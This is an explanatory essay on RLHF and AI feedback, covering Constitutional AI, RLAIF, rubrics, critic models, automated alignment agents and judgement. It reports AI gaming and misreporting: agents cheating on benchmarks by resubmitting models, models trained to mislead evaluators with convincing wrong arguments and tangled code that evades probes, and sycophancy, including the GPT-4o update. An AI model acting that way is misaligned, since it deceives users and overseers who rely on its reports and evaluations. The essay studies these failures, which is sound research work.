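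Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought that a wider group should revise them. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested whether a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, could suffice to guide the feedback. Large models trained this way became fairly harmless, but longer lists of principles gave finer control over particular harms. Both methods use the principles to guide the grader. Teaching the policy itself the contents of its constitution is a separate technique.

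### Human and AI labels compared

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 Google paper by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, isolated the effect of replacing human labellers with a model, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. The researchers took existing sets of human comparisons, had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label the same kinds of pairs, and trained one policy from each set of labels. The policies and reward models all started from the smallest PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators then judged the policies' answers on three tasks.

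| Labels used in training | Summaries: preferred to the SFT model | Helpful dialogue: preferred to the SFT model | Harmless dialogue: answers judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 64% |

In head-to-head comparisons, evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the one trained on human feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither rate differs significantly from a tie. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining AI and human labels gave no improvement over human labels alone.

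Evaluators marked each answer separately as harmless or harmful, so a flat refusal could pass. The 12-point lead on harmlessness therefore doesn't show that the answers were useful.

Lee and colleagues also used human judgement to set up the grader. They tried several ways of instructing PaLM 2 and kept whichever best matched human choices on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. For summaries, they ran this test only on pairs where the human rater had been very confident. Without human comparisons, they could not have told which instructions worked.

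They also tried dropping the reward model. Instead, a model grades each new answer during reinforcement learning by assigning probabilities to the scores from 1 to 10, and the weighted average becomes the reward. If it gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the answer scores 7.1. Evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained this way 60% of the time over those from a policy trained through a reward model, with AI labellers of the same size. This method avoids the problem of a reward model going stale. However, the grader isn't updated during the run, so if the policy finds a kind of answer that the grader overrates, the grader will keep overrating it.

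These experiments are old for this field, and today's graders are far more capable than PaLM 2. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, still relies on the work of Lee's team for the finding that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. The review treats the AI labeller as a stand-in for human raters, with a bias that needs measuring, and describes work on using a few good human labels to correct many cheap AI ones. The evidence for parity is good on tasks that most people can judge in a minute or two, but it is little guide to legal drafting or medical advice, where human labels cost the most.

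### Rubrics and critics

Developers now use rubrics for expert work of that kind. A pharmacist might write one for the question of whether two medicines are safe together, giving 6 points for naming the interaction, 3 for listing the symptoms that need urgent care, and 1 for plain language. A grading model checks each item and adds up the points. An answer that names the interaction in plain language but leaves out the symptoms gets 7 out of 10, while one that misses the interaction gets at most 4, however clear it is.

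A comparison would have lost this information. With a rubric, the pharmacist sets the weights directly and only once for any number of answers to that question. But the rubric covers only what the pharmacist thought of. If an answer otherwise earns full marks but recommends a dangerous third drug, it loses no points unless an item forbids that.

Critic models help human raters rather than replace them. The critic lists the faults it finds in an answer, and the rater reads the list before judging. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), trained one on code in which contractors had deliberately inserted mistakes. On naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's criticisms to human-written ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and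 reported fewer imaginary ones, which is a reason to keep both. Critic models save less labour than the other substitutes, since someone still reads every answer that gets a label.

### Automating the repair

Raters do only part of the human work behind a well-behaved model. Researchers also have to notice problems, such as the model flattering people, and work out what training would stop them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the task of working out the training to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8.

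They chose ten failures, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy), deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They paired each failure with a small open model to repair, with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, and three to five benchmarks to measure progress. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU, checked its score and tried again.

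For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method that improved results on two benchmarks but not on a third scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged general ability or copied answers from a stronger model.

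For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method, and together covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't help them.

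Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers submitted one idea and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so being able to make that many attempts is a real advantage of the agents as well as a flaw in the experiment.

An early test on a much stronger model points to the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The repaired model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The best recipe used about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than the 1.4 million human comparisons behind Llama 2. However, the unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only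 those ten failures.

People had already decided what to repair and how to measure it. When agents worked against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so generalisation depended heavily on the choice of several different benchmarks. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. A monitoring model caught these attempts, and none became a reported method.

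### Where nothing can be scored

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task with no such measure. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of tool use.

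With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty. Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested were within two standard deviations of chance, which is about the same range, so the benchmark can't reliably rank them. The results do show that improvement elsewhere hasn't produced an obvious improvement on this benchmark.

The human figure is also less reliable than it looks. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs and Baig's team kept only the judgements made with strong confidence, and to 77% once the team also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. The benchmark therefore consists of cases where experts held firm views, and its labels record their opinions, not which project would have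 succeeded. A LessWrong reader objected in a comment on *TASTE* that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model used little text to reason and couldn't search the web.

Models do better at research decisions when the problem is fixed and experiments give an answer. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight set problems while a separate agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, though the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37. Together with the results on alignment failures, this suggests that the obstacle is the lack of a score more than anything special about research. When no benchmark exists, developers would most like a grader to judge questions such as whether a project is worth doing at all, but a grader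 whose accuracy is close to chance would be a poor source of reward.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align.

### Does a grader inherit its teachers' mistakes?

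One worry about AI feedback is that the grader learned from people and so passes their errors on to the next model. *Constitutional AI* describes an assistant that wasn't evasive, although raters had rewarded evasiveness. They did this in the harmlessness comparisons, but the process started with an assistant trained only on the helpfulness comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that developers can leave a known error out of the training data, not that a grader can overcome an error it has already learned.

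Graders also make mistakes that don't come from preference data. The PaLM 2 models that Lee's team used as labellers had not been through reinforcement learning, but their choices still depended on which answer came first, especially in the smaller models. The team easily corrected for this by asking twice, with the order reversed, and averaging the results. The effect of length is harder to interpret. Policies trained on human labels and on AI labels both wrote longer answers than the SFT model. This could be a shared bias, or the longer answers could have been better, and both policies still beat the SFT model after a correction for length.

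Inheritance is real but partial, and the bigger difference may be in how errors combine. If three raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time. Asking one model three times helps much less if it has a consistent preference, such as for confident prose, because it will probably make the same choice each time. Human raters also share some mistakes, which voting doesn't remove. But a company that uses one grader for every label exposes every label to that grader's particular mistakes.

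### The work that is left

A small random sample is enough to check the grader for common errors. If people recheck 400 randomly chosen labels and agree with 92% of them, the true rate of agreement is probably within three points of that, whether the grader produced ten thousand labels or ten million. But if the grader approves something dangerous once in 10,000 labels, a sample of 400 has a 96% chance of containing no example. People have to search for such rare errors deliberately, as the crowdworkers did when they wrote provocative prompts for *Constitutional AI*. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues make the related point that with less human input, people have fewer chances to notice that an answer is false.

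AI feedback removes a good deal of human labour. Writing ten principles takes less work than making 40,000 comparisons, and nobody has to repeat those comparisons whenever the policy changes. Some of the remaining work moves to fewer, more specialised people, who write principles and rubrics, build benchmarks and examine labels that look wrong. This work recurs, because a rubric for one medical question doesn't cover the next and, as Chen and colleagues note, benchmarks need replacing as models outgrow them.

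Deciding what counts as a failure has proved the hardest part of the raters' work to hand over to AI. The agents that repaired ten failures could start only after someone had named each failure and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast new kinds of failure, and building a system that turns a few examples of a failure into a full evaluation, though that system would still need the examples. When Anthropic's early assistant began recommending therapy to mildly annoyed users, no benchmark tested for this, and a person had to read the replies and decide that something was wrong with them.

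## Is this babysitting, and what would instilling judgement mean?

Someone who reads a model's replies and corrects its bad habits looks a little like a babysitter, who keeps a child out of trouble for an evening but isn't expected to make the child wiser. People who see RLHF this way may have any of three complaints: developers have to keep supplying corrections, the resulting products suit only work that a person supervises, or correcting a model's behaviour guarantees nothing about the underlying system.

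Each complaint needs its own evidence. Developers do keep going back to raters, but partly for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement, just as an employee with excellent judgement still has to be told when the company changes its refund policy.

### Work that somebody watches

Diogo Almeida, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, makes the complaint about watched work in *Jev CEO*, a conference talk (Almeida, 2026). He distinguishes assistance from automation. An assistant has to satisfy the person guiding its work, while automation runs on a server and has to get the task right unsupervised. Almeida counts both ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as assistance. In his account, Claude Code still behaves like a model trained to win approval. He thinks this helps explain why models can solve very hard mathematics problems while customer service still needs people to make decisions.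 He complains that businesses let a model walk customers through the help pages but keep the expensive decisions for staff.

The editors who turned the talk into an article point out that feedback during training doesn't require anyone to supervise the model in use. How closely people watch also varies a lot. In *The Five Levels*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) relays a scale of AI-assisted programming. At one level programmers review every line, and at a higher one they agree the plans and leave the work to agents. In Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), an Anthropic spokesperson put automation at 43% of AI use and collaboration at 57%. Those figures are old, and people who hand over a whole task may still check the result, but the figures don't suggest that the technology works only under supervision.

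Almeida makes a better argument about confidence in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026). He writes that a model that gets a task right 95% of the time can't automate it unless it shows when it is in the other 5%. Suppose a model decides 1,000 refund requests and gets 50 wrong. If it expresses the same confidence in every decision, a person has to check all 1,000. If it marks 100 as doubtful and those include 45 of the mistakes, a person can check only those 100, leaving five mistakes in the other 900. A shop could probably accept that many wrong refunds, though the same number of errors would be unacceptable in a hospital's drug doses.

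This argument concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Almeida thinks RLHF damages calibration because expressions of doubt are easy for a reward model to detect and penalise. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues raise a different problem. A model can assign a very high probability to the words "I'm not sure" because people usually write about the subject that way, so the words don't indicate how reliable the answer is.

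Almeida also sells a remedy, Jev, which his company TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Jev is a model that returns choices, scores and probabilities instead of text. The company calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Almeida writes that Jev can't hallucinate, but a model that can return only "refund" or "no refund" can still choose the wrong one. In Huxiu's *对话Jev创始人* (2026), an interview published a month later, he acknowledged that Jev's calibration and reliability still had clear room for improvement.

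RLHF may well make it harder to tell when a model is unsure, but whether someone needs to watch the model still depends on how often it errs and how serious its errors are.

### Paint on a rusty car

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has likened RLHF to a paint job on a rusty car, which hides the rust from a buyer but doesn't repair the car.

Calling RLHF babysitting is unfair as a description of the mechanism, because RLHF changes the same parameters that produce all the model's text and adds no outer layer. It is more accurate as a warning about guarantees, since RLHF makes unwanted answers rarer but not impossible. Suppose the starting model gives an answer 1% of the time, and that answer's reward is 5 points below that of every alternative. With β = 1, the formula for the best policy divides the answer's probability by nearly 150, to about 0.007%.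 A service that received a million such requests a day would still give that answer about 68 times.

One can doubt that a model's behaviour is guaranteed without doubting that the model generalises. In a February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton explains that a neural network finds regularities in its data and extends them to new data, so it could recognise a unicorn without ever having seen one. A model could handle nearly all unfamiliar requests well, and its developers could still have no guarantee about the rest.

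Other kinds of training don't provide that assurance either. Developers who use imitation, AI feedback or reinforcement learning with automatic checks can still only sample the network's behaviour. Hinton's image is therefore an argument against relying on training alone, and applying it only to RLHF is a little unfair.

### From comparisons to constant correction

The argument behind the complaint about endless corrections is that comparisons record what raters liked but not why. Many policies fit the same comparisons, and training selects whichever of them scores well. The comparisons therefore don't determine how the model will behave in cases nobody rated, so people have to keep correcting it.

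A single comparison leaves out the rater's reason for choosing. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that the raters may not have shared a standard, because Anthropic let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The critics argue that this invites inconsistency and dilutes ethical standards.

Thousands of comparisons can reveal more than any one of them. If raters choose a curt, correct answer over a charming, wrong one nine times out of ten, they can't care mainly about charm. A developer can search the data for pairs like that, or pay someone to write them. Without that effort, the data will contain few such pairs.

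### Many policies fit the same choices

Suppose a shop takes back unworn clothes within 30 days and uses a model to answer refund requests. In the rated examples, raters preferred refunds for customers who asked politely within 30 days and refusals for customers who asked rudely after that. The model could have learned to decide by the date, by the customer's politeness, or by whether the customer tried to return the item in time, which usually gives the same result as the date. All three policies fit every example.

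The number of policies that fit the same ratings can be very large. Five yes-or-no facts about each request make 32 kinds of request. If the ratings settle how to handle 20 of them, and there are two ways to handle each of the other 12, then 2^12, or 4,096, policies agree on everything the raters saw.

The argument is weakest here because a pretrained model doesn't treat those 4,096 policies as equally likely. Its training text contained a vast number of complaints, apologies, contracts and quarrels about fairness, so it probably already has something close to the idea of a customer who did everything right and still got no help. Feedback only has to pick out that idea from the others the model has, which should take far less data than teaching it from nothing.

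Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of RLHF gives a rough idea of how much this helps. If the model starts out treating the policy about trying in time as 1,000 times more likely than the policy about politeness, comparisons that both policies predict equally well leave those odds unchanged. The model behaves well mostly because of pretraining.

Now suppose polite customers sway the raters slightly. The politeness policy predicts some of the resulting comparisons with probability 0.8, while the other policy predicts them with probability 0.5. Each of these comparisons multiplies the odds in favour of the politeness policy by 1.6, so 15 of them overturn the other policy's 1,000-to-1 advantage. These numbers are only an illustration, since a network doesn't store a list of policies with odds attached. Still, good starting concepts seem to protect much better against too few ratings than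 against ratings that are consistently wrong.

### Selecting for approval

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has criticised RLHF as "barely" reinforcement learning. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he calls the reward model "just a vibe check". A program learning a board game is rewarded for winning, whereas a reward model gives high scores to the kinds of answers that raters tend to like, as a proxy for solving the user's problem. Karpathy adds that developers can't run RLHF for very long because of over-optimisation.

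Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly demonstrated real reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open domain. Training with verifiable rewards has since changed this for mathematics and code. He gave rewriting Java code in Python as an example of a task without an objective reward, but unit tests can largely check the result. Telling a joke, another of his examples, still has no such test.

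Karpathy is right about the target, but the KL penalty and early stopping keep the policy near the starting model, even if policies further away would score higher. The starting model has already learned many human concepts, so looking for a high-scoring policy among those that resemble it is much better than searching all the policies that raters might like.

Selection by approval can also produce someone who cares about more than approval. Children learn partly from praise and scolding, and many grow into adults who behave well when nobody is watching. In the personal essay *Diapers*, Barraqueira compares RLHF to potty training, with the trainer as a caregiver who patiently points out successes and "accidents". Potty training ends, and the child then manages alone. If RLHF worked the same way, it would be closer to an upbringing than to babysitting.

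Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, rejects the idea that parents train their children in this sense. In a comment under *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he describes the brain as running a form of reinforcement learning with innate rewards, in which eating when hungry is good, pain is bad, and there is something like a drive to feel liked or admired. Praise works on a child because of that evolved drive, which parents can't change.

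Byrnes compares parents to people paid to play Go against a program that learns only from those games. The players influence the program, but it learns to beat them, including by exploiting their weaknesses. If they wanted it to play cautiously, they could do little except lose on purpose whenever it did. By contrast, an RLHF rater who wants more caution can pick the more cautious answer.

This weakens the parenting analogy as evidence for or against RLHF. Children's success is poor evidence that approval alone could give a model judgement, since approval is only one of the rewards acting on a child. Raters also influence a model more directly than parents influence a child, so the difficulty of raising children isn't good evidence that RLHF will fail. Byrnes's account of the brain is itself a hypothesis, and he says nobody has yet invented the learning algorithm he has in mind.

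### Christiano's first step

The comparisons don't determine how the model behaves in unrated cases, but it won't necessarily behave badly in them. The concepts it starts with may determine what it does there, and only experiments can show how often the result is correct.

The raters have also finished their work by the time customers use the model, so if the model mishandles a strange refund request, any correction comes too late for that customer. In this respect, RLHF is more like leaving a teenager in charge of the house after a long talk about the rules than like babysitting.

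Paul Christiano, who led much of the early research on RLHF, never expected the simple version to be enough. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he gives two reasons. People find it hard to evaluate the consequences of a model's actions, and a model might behave well until it could suddenly do serious harm. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to took little interest in these problems because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons. Christiano wanted to get the basic method working so that people could observe its failures and build better methods on top of it, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the result.

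Christiano also answers the charge that RLHF covers up problems, which is close to Hinton's complaint about the paint. He accepts that RLHF can remove visible problems and leave hidden ones. But he argues that researchers can still train models without it. They can also deliberately use weak overseers and have stronger ones check the results, which gives them realistic examples of models misleading the people who judge them. He doubts that developers without RLHF would turn to deeper repairs, and thinks they would find another quick fix or use RLHF later, when it had become easier.

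He seems right about how developers behave. Developers would still have had plenty of shallow fixes if nobody had invented RLHF, and Christiano believes ChatGPT would have been about as successful if it had been trained to imitate good dialogues instead. One commenter strongly disagreed, crediting RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and blaming it for an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

None of this shows that the first step leads to a second. Christiano concedes that if training on human evaluations can't work for very capable systems, most of the benefits he claims aren't real. He doesn't think anyone has shown that it can't. He considers it a completely open empirical question whether models will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures.

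Rohin Shah, who heads safety and alignment work on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, took a similar position in a December 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. He granted that models might generalise badly once they are powerful enough to take over, but argued that developers can already work on the underlying problems, such as overseeing systems more capable than people. The two also discussed why success with today's models is weak evidence about such systems.

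### What judgement is

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls good judgement *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. He observes that a young person can excel at geometry without being practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular situations and takes experience. He also thinks people become just by doing just things, as builders learn by building.

Aristotle therefore gives defenders of RLHF some support, since he thinks practice comes before wisdom. But he also says that to act as a just person does, someone has to know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character. A rater who sees only an answer can't check whether a model meets these conditions.

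John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) explains why a rulebook can't replace this kind of wisdom. McDowell argues that however carefully people wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Part of being kind is noticing what a situation calls for, such as seeing that a colleague would rather not discuss something.

If McDowell is right, a longer rulebook won't solve the shop's difficulties with refunds. Training on cases might be more promising, because nobody has to state the rule that connects them. But it will work only if the model responds to the facts that made the good answers good, and the politeness policy shows how a model could fit every example without doing so.

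For a model, judgement means acting well in cases nobody prepared it for, by responding to the facts that make an action right. People who disagree about whether models are conscious can still use this definition, because they can test for judgement by observing a model's behaviour.

### Four tests and a late return

A customer writes to the shop on day 34 to return an unworn jacket. If there is nothing more to the story, the model should politely refuse. But suppose the customer asked on day 3 how to send the jacket back, and the shop didn't reply until day 33. The shop caused the delay, so the customer should get the money back.

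One test of judgement is whether the model changes its answer when relevant facts change, but not when irrelevant ones do. Here are four versions of the request and the answers three policies would give.

| Request on day 34 | Right answer | Policy: go by the date | Policy: go by politeness | Policy: go by who caused the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, no earlier message | Refuse | Refuse | Refund | Refuse |
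| Polite, shop ignored an earlier message | Refund | Refuse | Refund | Refund |
| Rude, no earlier message | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Rude, shop ignored an earlier message | Refund | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |

A model that goes by the date and a model that goes by politeness each get two answers out of four right, so an accuracy score can't distinguish them, but pairs of requests can. Neither model changes its answer when the decisive fact changes, but the one that goes by politeness changes its answer whenever the tone changes. Testers can run thousands of such pairs, as long as somebody has decided which facts should matter.

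Another test is whether the model acts well in new kinds of cases. Suppose the customer has died, and on day 50 his or her daughter finds the jacket with its tags still on and writes to the shop. Reasonable people might disagree about the refund, so a tester shouldn't look for one correct ruling. A good reply would consider why the deadline exists. If it is mainly there to stop people wearing clothes for a season and then returning them, that reason hardly applies here. The model should then make an exception if the shop has authorised it to, and otherwise pass the request to someone who can. Exceeding its authority would also be a failure of judgement, even if the result was kind.

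Judgement should also hold up under pressure. Customers repeat themselves, threaten one-star reviews and claim to be friends of the owner. None of this shows who caused the delay, so it shouldn't change the answer. A screenshot of the message from day 3 is relevant evidence, and a model that treats every further plea as manipulation will wrongly ignore it. Since customers can forge screenshots, a sensible model would check the shop's own records before deciding. A model that simply went by the date would never give in to pressure either, which is one reason not to rely on this test alone.

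The hardest thing to test is whether the model avoids its raters' mistakes. Suppose the raters tended to believe customers who wrote fluent English and to doubt those who didn't. A model that learned perfectly from them would reproduce the prejudice, while a model with judgement would give the same answer to two customers whose letters differed only in fluency. Because the ratings contain the mistake, developers need some other standard to check the model against, such as records of which customers had written on day 3. Sometimes they can use the raters' revised opinions after the raters see the two letters side by side.

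But developers want a model that is right where its raters were wrong, not one that overrides them whenever its judgement differs from theirs. Without an independent standard, developers can't tell whether a model has corrected for the raters' prejudice or acquired a new one.

### Two senses of understanding

Passing all these tests would be good evidence that a model grasps, in some sense, why an action is right. People who call RLHF a poor substitute for understanding may mean this kind of understanding. They may also mean the developers' understanding of which internal processes in the model produce an answer, and whether those processes would work as well in another situation.

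Either kind of understanding can exist without the other. The shop's owner may trust an experienced assistant's decisions about refunds without knowing what happens in the assistant's brain. A programmer can understand every line of a program that refuses all requests after day 30, even though the program doesn't understand why lateness matters.

The distinction also explains how Hinton can consistently hold that models understand what people say to them and that developers don't know what they have built. In an October 2025 interview with Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he says that models understand in much the same way people do. His remark about the rusty car concerns what developers can vouch for.

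Even if a model passed every test, its developers would still have reason to look inside it. They can run only so many tests, and a model that could tell a test from ordinary use might behave differently in each. Looking inside might show whether the model decides to refund because the shop replied slowly or because of something else that tends to accompany slow replies.

People rarely need this kind of evidence about one another. A shop owner who sees a new assistant handle a few difficult returns fairly can guess well how the assistant will handle an exchange, or a customer in tears, because the owner has a lifetime's experience of other people. Developers have only a few years' experience of language models, and each new model may differ from the last, so a few fair decisions by a model are weaker evidence of what it will do next.

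## What happens when raters reward what only looks right?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the leaves on a lemon tree are turning yellow. Answer A confidently blames a lack of iron and recommends a plant feed. Answer B says overwatering is more likely, adds that a lack of iron looks similar, and suggests feeling the soil first. B is right, but a rater who has two minutes and can't examine the tree has to judge the answers by how they sound, and six in ten raters choose A.

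A reward model trained on many choices like this one learns to score confident diagnoses above careful ones. It is working properly, because it is trained to predict which answers raters prefer, whether they choose from knowledge or react to tone.

If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's score 0.41 above B's. Suppose the starting model gives A 30% of the time and B the other 70%. We can then use the formula for the best policy to calculate how often the trained model gives the wrong answer.

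| Training | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| β = 1 | 39% |
| β = 0.5 | 49% |
| β = 0.2 | 76% |
| β = 0.1 | 96% |

The raters chose the wrong answer only 60% of the time, but a policy with a weak KL penalty gives it almost every time. The reward model matches the raters exactly, so this isn't over-optimisation. Hiring more raters like them wouldn't help, because if 101 such raters voted on the two answers, the wrong one would win about 98% of the time.

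Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training which changes a model only slightly makes a bad kind of answer more common when the starting model's bad answers have a higher average reward than its good ones. That average depends on how wide a margin raters prefer one answer to another by. Suppose raters compare answers that agree with a user's false belief with answers that correct it. In nine pairings out of ten, the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time. In the tenth, it contains something absurd and loses 99% of the time. The agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher in each of the nine pairings and 4.60 lower in the tenth, which averages to 0.09 lower, so the reward model slightly favours correcting the user. Mistakes that nearly every rater notices can outweigh many that raters miss, so the dangerous mistakes are those that hardly anybody notices.

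### Agreeing with the user

The best-studied error of this kind is sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants reviewed an argument more favorably if the user claimed to like it. When users said they didn't think an answer was right, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Ignorance can't explain all of this, because assistants that could correctly name a poem's author often went along with a user who credited the poem to someone else.

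Sharma and colleagues checked whether raters had encouraged this by examining 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its early assistant. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred. It predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance by more than about six percentage points. The raters also rewarded truthfulness, so they seem to have wanted the truth but also favored agreement a little.

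In a second experiment, researchers collected 266 popular misconceptions and had the reward model behind Claude 2 score replies to a user who believed them. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception beat a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually won, but they lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model. But training hard against a reward model selects for persuasive replies in much the same way.

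The effect on finished models was less clear. Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes during reinforcement learning, but an older Claude became less likely to do so when the researchers used best-of-n sampling with the same reward model. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it away, which is a weaker claim than saying the reward model caused it.

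### Convincing and wrong

Raters can also misjudge work that isn't a matter of opinion, because it is hard to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effects of training in such cases. They used two models with 7 billion parameters each, small even at the time. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Both tasks have known solutions, so the researchers could check whether people's judgements were correct.

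They trained the reading model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments like these, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

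Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew Python judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
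| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved in any of the three. In the first, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't being careless. Its code had become tangled, which forced them to rely on their own tests. On one problem, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its layout was so clear that the mistake was easy to find. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued consistently for one side, whereas the untrained one sometimes ended up defending the other.

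Wen and colleagues also tried to detect these errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these errors.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the 27th, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

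OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published that week, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

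Adding a new reward can make a flattering answer beat an honest one, even if the old reward doesn't change. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.2 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60.

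OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but it could hardly have caught the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had caused it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it.

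OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases for behaviour problems, even when users react well, and to giving more weight to what expert testers notice. These changes mostly improve the checks. For training, the company promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but users can be satisfied with wrong advice for years.

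### Sycophancy in 2026 models

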